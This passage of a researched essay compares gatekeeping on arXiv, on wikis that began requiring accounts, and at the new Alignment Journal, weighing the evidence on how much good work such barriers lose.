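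A better test would compare newcomers' papers from just before and just after the change. If endorsement mainly keeps out weak papers, journals should accept a larger share of the later group. If it keeps out people without connections regardless of the quality of their work, the share should stay about the same.

### Independent researchers and the moderators' workload

People without an institution were complaining about endorsement before the January change. An independent researcher wrote to arXiv on 11 January 2026, ten days before the new rule applied to every field, and published the exchange as an *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher argued that the requirement disproportionately harms disabled people, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that it kept no list of endorsers beyond what the site shows. According to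 the letter, arXiv closed the request without responding to the researcher's proposal for provisional submissions that staff would review.

Hacker News commenter mindcrime supported the January rule but was distressed at how much harder it might be for independent researchers to get a first paper accepted. The rule didn't formally change anything for them, but they now compete for endorsers' time with students and junior staff who used to get in automatically.

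Some endorsers are already overloaded. Martin Monperrus receives many requests and blames generative AI for part of the increase in requests. He has published three steps that newcomers must complete before he will endorse them, starting with a verified LinkedIn profile. This is an understandable way to screen strangers, but it isn't arXiv's rule. arXiv has passed some of its screening work to unpaid authors, who can each set their own standards or ignore requests.

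arXiv's own position is also difficult. The 40,363 submissions in September 2026 were about twice as many as in September 2024, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets. In the whole of 2023, arXiv had 30,000. It had about 300 volunteer moderators in January 2026. If the number hasn't changed much, each now faces around 135 submissions a month, compared with about 83 in 2023. Sigurðsson said that the growing number of papers held back for review puts "a major strain" on both moderators and staff.

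Requiring endorsements could reduce the volume of papers only slightly. Newcomers account for about a fifth of posted papers, so a 13.3% fall in newcomers removes around 3% of the total. Submissions rose by more than half between September 2025 and September 2026, despite the new rule.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month and at most three papers in progress. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out how many papers to reasonably expect from authors who use AI. Unlike LessWrong's automatic limits, the cap doesn't depend on status, so it restricts prolific insiders more than newcomers with a single paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noted that it applies only to the person who submits, and expected large collaborations to take turns submitting. arXiv still received 42,000 new papers in October,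 according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though it might have received even more without the limit.

Prachee Avasthi (2026) objected that the amount of research arXiv can publish now depends on how much time its volunteers have, even though AI lets researchers get results in days instead of months. Rejected papers count toward arXiv's monthly submission limit, so a mistaken rejection can use up half of an author's allowance for the month. Avasthi accepted that arXiv had a hard problem, since submissions to its main AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years.

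The provisional route proposed in the open letter would help people without connections, but someone would have to read their papers. If newcomers still send about a fifth of submissions, they send roughly 8,500 papers a month. If a tenth of those papers came through the new route, reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 70 hours a month, less than half of a full-time job. But Ginsparg argued that moderators often can't spot a fluent paper with nothing in it unless they read more carefully, so five minutes may be too little. At half an hour each, the work would take more than 400 hours a month, or between two and three full-time jobs at an organization with nearly 30 staff.

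## Wikis that began to require accounts

Wang could not judge the papers missing from arXiv, but wikis record every edit, and editors undo the ones they think are bad. Researchers can therefore estimate how much good work a wiki loses when it begins to require accounts. Creating an account takes perhaps a minute and nobody judges the applicant, so edits are lost because people are deterred from contributing, not because they are wrongly rejected.

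### How Hill and Shaw measured the loss

In 2012, Hill and Shaw got a list of 181 wikis that had begun to require accounts for editing. All were on Wikia (now Fandom), a company that hosts wikis on video games, television shows and many other subjects. They kept the 136 that had been regularly active and had received some edits from people without accounts before the change and almost none afterward. Including the other 45 made the effects slightly smaller. They checked a random tenth of the wikis and found no sign that anyone had announced the change beforehand, so most contributors probably couldn't prepare for it.

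Their comparison covered 16 weeks, eight on each side of the change. The model gives each wiki its own curve over time and looks for a sudden jump when the rule starts:

ln(expected edits) = τ × Required + wiki's usual level + wiki's own trend

"Required" works like "Post" in Wang's model, so τ measures the average jump. Edits that other people left in place fell by 34% (τ = −0.412).

An edit counted as bad if another user later restored the page to exactly its previous state. Every other edit counted as kept, even if it only added a comma. Hill and Shaw therefore used a second measure, which multiplies the number of words in an edit by the number of later revisions they survive, up to seven. A ten-word sentence scores 70 if it survives seven revisions and 0 if the next editor deletes it.

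The model gives these weekly figures for a typical wiki:

| Measure | Before | After | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits later undone | 44 | 10 | −77% | −83% to −69% |
| Edits kept | 617 | 409 | −34% | −45% to −21% |
| Surviving-word score | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% | −56% to −30% |
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% | +9% to +37% |

### About six good edits lost for each bad one

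A typical wiki avoided 34 bad edits a week and lost 208 good ones, or about six good edits for each bad one. Hill and Shaw put the figure at seven because they divided all 242 missing edits, including the bad ones, by 34. Given the ranges in the table, the ratio could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 9.

The rule did keep out a larger share of bad edits than of good ones. Bad edits fell from 6.7% to 2.4% of all edits, so an administrator looking only at the remaining edits would have seen a clear improvement. The rule still blocked more good edits than bad ones, mainly because so few edits were bad. If it blocked the same percentages of good and bad contributions on a site where 30% were bad, it would lose one good contribution for each bad one it avoided. In the invented forum, where 90% of submissions were weak, it would avoid about 20 weak posts for each good one lost. Nobody knows whether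 the percentages would carry over, but the calculation shows why a forum needs to know what share of its submissions are bad before it copies another site's rule.

Hill and Shaw thought these wikis lost more than they gained by requiring accounts, because undoing damage is usually easier than writing something worth keeping. They accepted that this could change if each bad contribution were very harmful. A fluent but empty research post probably does more harm than a rude word in an article about a video game.

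### Established editors also wrote less

People who had already edited with an account only had to log in, yet their kept edits fell by about 37% and their surviving-word score by about 38%. This is the most surprising result because, if anything, their counts would be expected to rise, since any edits they used to make without logging in would now appear under their names.

Hill and Shaw think that edits by people without accounts prompt regulars to act. For example, a regular who sees a clumsy new paragraph about a minor character might fix the grammar and then fill in what's missing. Hill and Shaw cite earlier research on Wikipedia by Gorbatâi, which Kiene and colleagues also cite as evidence that newcomers' edits tend to be poor and need fixing. The two findings are compatible because a weak contribution can still be useful if it shows someone better informed where there is a gap. The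 vague question about categories on MathOverflow drew in experts in much the same way.

Part of the fall in edits may be due to regulars having fewer bad edits to undo. Undoing a bad edit is itself an edit, and usually one that stays. With 34 fewer bad edits a week, up to 34 of the 208 lost edits could be repairs that were no longer needed. Leaving out all 34 would reduce the ratio of lost edits to prevented bad edits from six to about five. Fewer repairs probably don't explain the fall in surviving words, since undoing vandalism adds little new text.

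Part of the drop also comes from how the comparison defines established editors. Before the change, the group included people making their first edits that week, but afterward it excluded anyone new. A typical wiki had only about seven new accounts a week, though, and they would have had to write a great deal to account for a fall of more than a third. So some effect on regulars seems likely, though its size is uncertain. Hill and Shaw couldn't trace which edits prompted which replies, so how the change affected regulars is still a guess.

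### How far the result carries over

Administrators may have asked to require accounts at unusual moments. If a popular new episode brought a burst of vandals and helpful fans, the numbers of both would have fallen anyway once interest faded. Adjusting for each wiki's trend should account for some of this, but might miss a short spike. In one check, Hill and Shaw excluded administrators' own edits and found slightly larger effects.

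The results also differed a lot between wikis. Kept edits fell on 86 wikis and rose on 50. The number of new editors rose on average, but it fell on 73 wikis and rose on 60. The average increase depends on a few of the largest wikis and is not statistically significant without them. Some of the "new" editors had presumably been contributing for months without an account, so even a real increase wouldn't mean that more people had joined.

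Missing data could make the rule look worse than it was. When administrators delete a junk page, its edits disappear from the records, so the study undercounts the bad edits made before the change and perhaps how many the rule prevented. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether regulars eventually write more once they have less vandalism to deal with.

Even asking people to register can discourage them from editing. *Research:Value of IP Editing*, a Wikimedia page, describes a Wikipedia experiment that asked people without accounts to register before editing but let them decline. Registrations tripled, but overall productivity fell by 25% because fewer people finished the edit they had started. When the researchers made it clearer that people could continue without an account, productivity fell by 15%. This makes it less likely that Hill and Shaw's result came only from administrators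 acting at unusual times.

A research argument is very different from an edit. Someone who has spent 20 hours on a critique won't abandon it because a site requires an email address, and the discussion forums described here all require accounts to post. The closest equivalent to an edit is a short comment in which a passing expert points out a mistake. The expert gains little from commenting and may not bother if the comment has to wait for approval. Gates that take much more than a minute to pass, such as finding an endorser, could also deter longer work, but the evidence from wikis doesn't show how much.

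### Portuguese and Persian Wikipedia

Portuguese Wikipedia began requiring accounts on 4 October 2020. People without accounts committed 85% of its vandalism, according to Érico (2020), an editor who took part in the debate. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia* found "no significant negative impact" over the following nine months. Persian Wikipedia tried a similar rule for articles a year later, with worse results (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Measure impact of requiring login to edit articles on Persian Wikipedia*).

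| | 136 Wikia wikis | Persian Wikipedia | Portuguese Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Just before and just after | One week before, one week about two months later | October to December 2020 with a year earlier |
| Edits later undone | −77% | −45% | −47% |
| Edits kept | −34% | −18% | −1% |
| New accounts | +22% | No real change | +20% |
| Good edits lost for each bad one avoided | 6 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

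The comparison in the last row is inexact because the count of kept edits for both Wikipedias leaves out repairs and edits by automated accounts, while Hill and Shaw's count includes repairs.

The Portuguese result is the best evidence that requiring accounts can be nearly harmless. The requirement partly replaced other restrictions. In the first three months, administrators blocked 86% fewer users and locked 78% fewer pages than a year earlier. One editor said that administrators had also begun unlocking articles, which gave newcomers more to edit. Another explained that messages were now more likely to reach newcomers, because in Brazil a person without an account gets a different internet address each time they connect. Of the 19 editors who answered a survey, 14 supported the rule, though people it had driven away were unlikely to have responded.

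However, the Portuguese site may have lost good edits in a way that the comparison with the previous year doesn't show. Activity across all Wikipedias rose by 13.5% in those three months. If the Portuguese site would otherwise have grown at that rate, in good and bad edits alike, it lost nearly two good edits for each bad one it avoided. This loss is uncertain, because the Wikimedia Foundation made its own forecast of what would have happened without the rule and found no statistical evidence of harm. Bayer (2021), in *IP editors, inclusiveness and empathy, cyclones, and world heritage*, also noted that the foundation's methods were simpler than Hill and Shaw's.

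The Persian figures are weaker still, because they compare single weeks, and one of the site's users noticed that bad edits seemed to start falling a week or two before the rule. But the lack of new accounts is striking. The site told people without accounts that they could still suggest changes on an article's discussion page, but the same user saw no noticeable increase in suggestions there. It looked as though they "just gave up on editing altogether".

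The difference might come from how the two sites presented the rule. On the Portuguese site, the edit button led straight to the login page, and a banner explained why an account was necessary. The Persian site showed a message when someone tried to edit an article. Bayer suggests another reason an account could help newcomers on Wikipedia: only people with accounts get the features the foundation has built to support newcomers.

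The Persian rule expired in April 2022 because keeping it would have required users to agree again. Kiene and colleagues warned that strict measures that save a community from a flood of newcomers may be hard to change once growth slows. An end date is a useful precaution because those who want to keep a measure must then make the case for it.

### Review instead of a barrier

Some Wikipedias let anyone edit but hold back changes by newcomers and people without accounts until an established editor approves them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran et al., 2022) studied 17 language editions that adopted this system and found no strong evidence of a major effect on the community overall. Newcomers became less likely to return, but the change was extremely small.

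This is encouraging for first-post review, which also lets people write before anyone checks their work. But a wiki reviewer often has only a sentence or two to check, and LessWrong rejects many first posts. An author loses much more when moderators reject an essay than a wiki editor does when an edit appears a day late.

### Wikipedia's trial with new articles

From 14 September 2017 to 14 March 2018, English Wikipedia tested a restriction on new articles, which are somewhat like research posts. People could publish one directly only if their account was at least four days old and had made ten edits. Others could still edit existing articles or submit a draft for review. According to Kudpung's *ACTRIAL wrap-up* (2018), more than 500 editors took part in the 2011 discussion that first approved a trial, but the Wikimedia Foundation refused to run it then.

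The *Post-trial Research Report* (Warncke-Wang, 2018) compared the first two months of the trial with earlier years. The trial had no measurable effect on how many people registered or how much they edited. About 3.3% of new accounts were still editing in their fifth week, against 2.8% in similar periods before, but Warncke-Wang wasn't sure that the trial had caused the increase. Far fewer unsuitable articles appeared, but the articles that passed a basic check for spam and vandalism were no better than before.

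These results look much better than those from Wikia, probably because the trial didn't restrict the easiest contributions. Newcomers could fix a date immediately, and after ten small edits they could publish an article. A research forum could similarly let newcomers comment freely while it reviews their posts, although comments would then need some other check.

Much of the work moved to draft review. *Research:Autoconfirmed article creation trial* reports that newcomers submitted 137 drafts a day, compared with about 54 expected from earlier years, and the review queue grew. Only about 1.2% of pages started as drafts became articles. Other editors help much less with drafts than with published articles, so newcomers mostly had to work out the problems alone. If weak contributions are useful because they prompt others to improve them, that benefit is lost when nobody sees the draft.

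Earlier Wikimedia research, reported by infoDOCKET (2014), had found a similar problem. Nearly all articles that began as drafts survived once published, but steering newcomers toward drafts appeared to have substantially reduced the number of successful articles they wrote, presumably because reviews took so long. Checking only the published articles would have missed this apparent decline.

According to The Signpost (2018), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reviewers noticed a large increase in unsuitable pages when the trial ended, and in April 2018 the community made the restriction permanent with 88.8% support. Before the trial, accounts too new to qualify had been writing an estimated 50 to 100 articles a day that survived. Wikipedia's overall growth didn't fall significantly without them, so other articles may have made up the difference or the loss may have been too small to detect.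 Warncke-Wang couldn't tell whether the people who would have written those articles had left, and pointed out that some might have covered subjects Wikipedia neglects.

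## A peer-reviewed journal as an alternative for alignment research

A public post on an alignment forum, like a newcomer's draft on Wikipedia, can get little help from others because nobody has to read it closely. In 2026 a group of researchers started the Alignment Journal, which pays experts to review papers and publishes a summary of the reviewers' views with each paper it accepts.

Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run the Alignment Journal's operations. When the journal announced its staff in September, it had eight senior editors, who make the scholarly decisions, and seven advisers, who don't normally handle papers. At least four of the senior editors hold university posts, and another, Vanessa Kosoy, used to be a research associate at MIRI. The advisers include Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on AI safety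 at OpenAI. A pooled fund for AI safety donors is paying for the first year.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. At about that time, its website listed four papers under review and none published. One of the four is an "anti-literature review" of the weaknesses of about 23 methods for controlling superintelligent AI, so the editors are at least willing to consider criticism of the field's main approaches.

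### Two views of what forums do well

The founders of the AI Alignment Forum considered a journal but decided against it. They wrote in 2018 that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum offered "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The administrators later made a similar case in the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, listing immediate publication, easy sharing and quality ratings from many readers.

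When the Alignment Journal's founders explained their plans in April 2026, they acknowledged that online distribution is extremely rapid and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny. But they thought that anything except the most popular work often gets no deep review from an expert. Academic institutions regard forum comments as informal, so experts get little credit for writing them.

The founders also objected to the other venues. They thought traditional journals were slow and often unfamiliar with alignment, and that machine learning conferences put too much emphasis on short-term gains in capabilities and relied on rushed, weakly motivated reviewers. The organizers of one annual machine learning conference share some of these complaints. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the conference's papers, had always assigned reviewers to all of them at once. Its editors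 explained in October that this meant choosing reviewers by availability and not necessarily by expertise, and they switched to accepting papers year-round.

The two groups of founders may disagree partly because they mean different things by "comprehensive" review. It can mean that many people react to a post, or that somebody checks every step of it. A post with 40 upvotes has had the first kind, but the score doesn't show whether any voter worked through the proof. The ranking formula also gives popular posts more readers, and so more chances of a good comment. A forum could therefore review its best-known posts more thoroughly than any journal would and hardly review the rest. Someone could test this by counting how many Alignment Forum posts have a detailed reply from a relevant expert, but nobody seems to have.

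In the LessWrong discussion *Review AI Alignment posts*, one participant said that many people in the field wished it had more of a review process. But another wasn't excited about extending LessWrong's annual review to the Alignment Forum. They thought that comments on the two sites weren't very good at engaging with details, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a paper.

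One participant also raised a more basic objection, which applies to a journal too. Reviewers can fix sloppy arguments only if they reason better than the authors, and this participant doubted that they would, expecting them to repeat old disagreements. The journal's founders plan to recruit reviewers from neighboring disciplines to connect alignment research with the rest of academia. These reviewers should also be useful for checking proofs and experiments. They will probably help less with disputes about how a future superintelligent system would behave, since no existing discipline trains people to settle them.

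### Paying for a careful reading

The founders expected to pay $500 to $2,000 for most reviews, and about $3,000 per paper in total. They compared this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that they say it costs to produce a typical American research paper. Their proposed starting rates were:

- $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline
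- $300 for the reviewer who writes the public summary

These rates favor thorough reviews of long papers and quick reviews of short ones. Leaving out the payment for the summary, a reviewer would earn:

| Length of paper | Ordinary review, on the deadline | Ordinary review, three weeks early | Excellent review, on the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | $200 | $500 | $400 |
| 10 pages | $300 | $600 | $600 |
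| 20 pages | $500 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 40 pages | $900 | $1,200 | $1,800 |

For a paper of fewer than ten pages, a reviewer who has to choose would earn more by hurrying than by doing an excellent job. That would be a problem for a short counterexample, which one subtle mistake can invalidate. The founders presented the rates as an experiment and said they would change or scrap the payments if these had bad effects. They also worried that reviewers might come to think that editors pay more for favorable reviews, and that academics elsewhere might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some reviewers, including most who work for government organizations, can't accept payment. The journal plans to let them direct the money to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

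There isn't much evidence yet that paying reviewers works. The organizers of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the summary, or about $850 per paper. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply to authors after the conference. This might mean that the journal should also pay for quick replies, or that the first reports were prompt because of the conference's deadlines. In the second case, a journal without deadlines can't expect the same promptness.

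### What readers would learn from the reviewers

Most journals keep their reviews secret, so readers learn only that a paper passed review. The Alignment Journal's summary, originally called a reviewer abstract, is supposed to tell readers what a paper contributes, where it is weak and who would benefit from reading it. Reviewers can sign it.

One example from ODYSSEY is a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. Demski proves that, under certain conditions, an agent using this theory would never strictly prefer to modify itself. In the summary, Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals. He added that readers who wanted new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic, but that people interested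 in how to evaluate decision theories would find the paper worthwhile. A philosopher from outside the field could use this summary to decide whether to read the paper, and would learn much less from seeing that a post had 60 karma.

However, rejected papers don't get a summary. The journal plans to name reviewers by default only when it accepts a paper, and the founders concede that a reviewer could unjustly "torpedo" a good paper without anyone finding out who it was. LessWrong is more open about rejections, since it usually publishes a reason along with each rejected post.

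Authors also have some power over the summary. If the reviewers or editors won't change it, the authors can withdraw the paper. An editor who wants to keep the paper might agree to soften an important caveat. The ODYSSEY organizers had worried about fights between authors and reviewers, but there were very few.

The journal announces each paper that passes the editors' first check, so if one is never published, people can infer that the journal rejected it or the authors withdrew it. The founders recognized that this policy might deter authors, especially those from fields that don't use open review. Most feedback on the policy was positive, but the authors it would deter are probably less likely to read and comment on a new journal's plans.

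### AI tools in review

The Alignment Journal's policy on AI is almost the reverse of LessWrong's. Its founders published tentative rules in April that let authors and reviewers use any AI tools, as long as they take responsibility for every claim. Reviewers must also disclose their AI use to the others in the discussion. Editors may run an AI detector, but they treat a high score only as a reason to look more closely. A mathematician could therefore submit a correct proof in AI-written prose that LessWrong's software would reject. The difference makes sense if journal editors mainly care whether a claim is true, while forum moderators also care whether the author means it.

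The founders' first priority was to use language models to find reviewers. In a survey they cite, 75% of editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to accept. A model can suggest people in other fields whom an editor has never heard of, and the editor can ignore bad suggestions. The founders also want software to flag errors that an editor can check. If it proves accurate, it might eventually return flawed papers to their authors before an editor sees them, though authors could resubmit after considering the criticism. Reviewers would get an AI report only after writing their own, so that it wouldn't influence their first impressions, which is the same concern as herding on a forum.

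Several conferences have already tried AI review. For the 2026 conference of the AI association AAAI, software reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, in under 24 hours and for less than a dollar each. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, with an especially large gap for finding technical errors. But the software was weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said it had changed their evaluation.

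Models have improved a lot since then, so the results probably understate what they can do now. If software can check proofs easily, human reviewers will spend more of their time deciding whether a result matters, which is the judgment their tastes and blind spots influence most.

### How long each venue takes

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complained in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. Authors may also have to wait for a deadline. If a conference has one a year, someone who finishes a paper on a random day waits six months on average, for a total of about nine months. Researchers can shorten the wait by choosing among several conferences, but the journal's founders think none of them is a good venue for alignment research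 yet.

| Venue | When other people can read the work | When an expert responds |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum, for members | Immediately | No promise. Habryka said in 2021 that people who post on LessWrong can get replies the same day |
| Alignment Forum, for others | Usually at once on LessWrong. The administrators promise a decision on the forum within three days | The same |
| arXiv | After moderation and, for many newcomers, a search for an endorser | arXiv has no reviews or replies |
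| Conference | About three months after submission at the fastest, according to Hobbhahn in Transformer | During those months |
| Alignment Journal | Before submission, because authors must post a preprint first | Four weeks is the proposed deadline for a review, according to the Alignment Journal |

The journal won't delay the spread of an idea, because authors have to make their papers public before they submit them. Its reviews are an alternative to forum comments, and the table is too favorable to the forum on this point. Habryka was talking about replies in general, which may come from anyone, while the journal's reviewers are supposed to be experts who have read the whole paper.

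The table also makes the journal look faster than it is, because four weeks is a target and doesn't include the editors' first check, the search for reviewers or the authors' revisions. In October, the four papers on the journal's website needed nine reviewers in total but had three, and two of the papers had none. The journal had only just opened, so the shortage may not last, but it suggests that finding reviewers could take longer than the reviews.

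### Does work on forums reach other researchers?

Forum readers have spread some of the ideas they found there. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent alignment researchers say Yudkowsky's writings helped persuade them to enter the field. Christiano, whose posts disagreeing with Yudkowsky were among the best received on LessWrong, became head of safety at the US government's AI institute. People like these can bring an argument into a company or a government office without citing the post it came from.

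It is harder to measure the reach of the posts themselves. There seems to be no up-to-date count of how often academic papers cite them, and such a count would miss readers who use an idea without citing it. Demski's paper gives one example of how slowly an idea can move from a forum post to a published proof. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009. One of its main selling points is that it is supposed to choose itself, which Yudkowsky has suggested as a test of decision theories. By Demski's account, the first published proofs of this property came out in 2025, 16 years after Dai's proposal.

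### Did forums protect a young subject or its weak arguments?

That delay supports two interpretations. One is that academic journal editors would have had no interest in updateless decision theory in 2009, and it survived because a forum gave people somewhere to work on it. The other is that forum members discussed the theory for 16 years without the pressure from skeptical outsiders that might have produced a proof or a refutation much sooner.

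The field's history fits the first story fairly well. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Saphra said safety is now a hot topic in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. If people had needed a department's approval to work on alignment in 2010, these students would probably have had much less alignment research to read.

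But the subject's popularity doesn't show that the forums' arguments were good. Language models became powerful and donors put a lot of money into safety. Either change would have attracted researchers even if most of the early posts had been wrong. Academics could also have adopted the subject while ignoring the posts.

There is some evidence for the second story too. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability don't engage meaningfully with mainstream venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Transformer also quotes a paper on whether AI systems scheme against their developers, which warns that most papers claiming that they do come from a small, tight-knit set of overlapping authors, and compares their work to the failed attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago. When Krueger asked people outside academia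 why they didn't publish in the usual venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, which leaves out any critics they haven't met.

These are mostly complaints and warnings, though, and they don't show that the arguments are wrong. Reinvention is also common in young fields. For a better test, researchers could ask specialists who have never used the forum to check a random sample of posts that make technical claims for mistakes and overlooked earlier work. They could then count how many of these problems commenters had already pointed out. If the commenters had missed most of the serious ones, the second story would look much stronger.

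Until someone does this, I think the evidence favors the first story when it comes to alignment as a subject, but doesn't settle much about the quality of particular arguments. The journal could provide some of the missing evidence, because it plans to use outside reviewers and publish data about its process. But authors will probably submit the work they are most confident in, so the journal's reviewers will see stronger work on average than a forum's readers do.

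### What the journal would leave out

The journal is looking for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. It welcomes theorems and formal frameworks, and it also accepts arguments in words if they are "precise enough to be wrong". Its editors will normally decline the following without sending them to reviewers:

- interpretability results that describe what the researchers found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish
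- tests of what models can do, or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- new benchmarks and datasets
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

For now, the journal is also unlikely to review work on AI governance or on the effects of AI on society. All of these can appear on a forum. The journal would have considered Hase's review of interpretability research only if it qualified as deep synthesis. The Alignment Forum's moderators may have undervalued interpretability without noticing, whereas the journal excludes part of it by a written rule. The written rule is easier on authors because they can read it before they spend months on a paper.

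A journal would be worst for early ideas. On MathOverflow, nine people turned a vague question about categories into one they could answer. An alignment researcher with an equally vague idea would have to make it precise before the journal would consider it, and might need a forum's help to do that. Someone with a three-paragraph objection to a post could perhaps expand it into a paper, but people would probably have stopped discussing the post by the time reviewers had read it.

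The journal may be a better place than a forum for technical refutations. Its editors say they want more negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to formalize an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. On LessWrong, a technical refutation can lose visibility because few voters can follow it. At the journal, it has to convince only an editor and two or three reviewers chosen because they can follow the argument.

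Newcomers would still have to pass another organization's screening before submitting to the journal. It requires a preprint under the author's own name on one of five servers, such as arXiv or PhilPapers, so a newcomer may need an arXiv endorsement, and reviewers can easily see that they have never heard of the author. The journal makes exceptions for kinds of paper that a server doesn't allow, such as position papers in computer science, which arXiv won't post until a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. It hasn't announced an exception for people who can't find an endorser.
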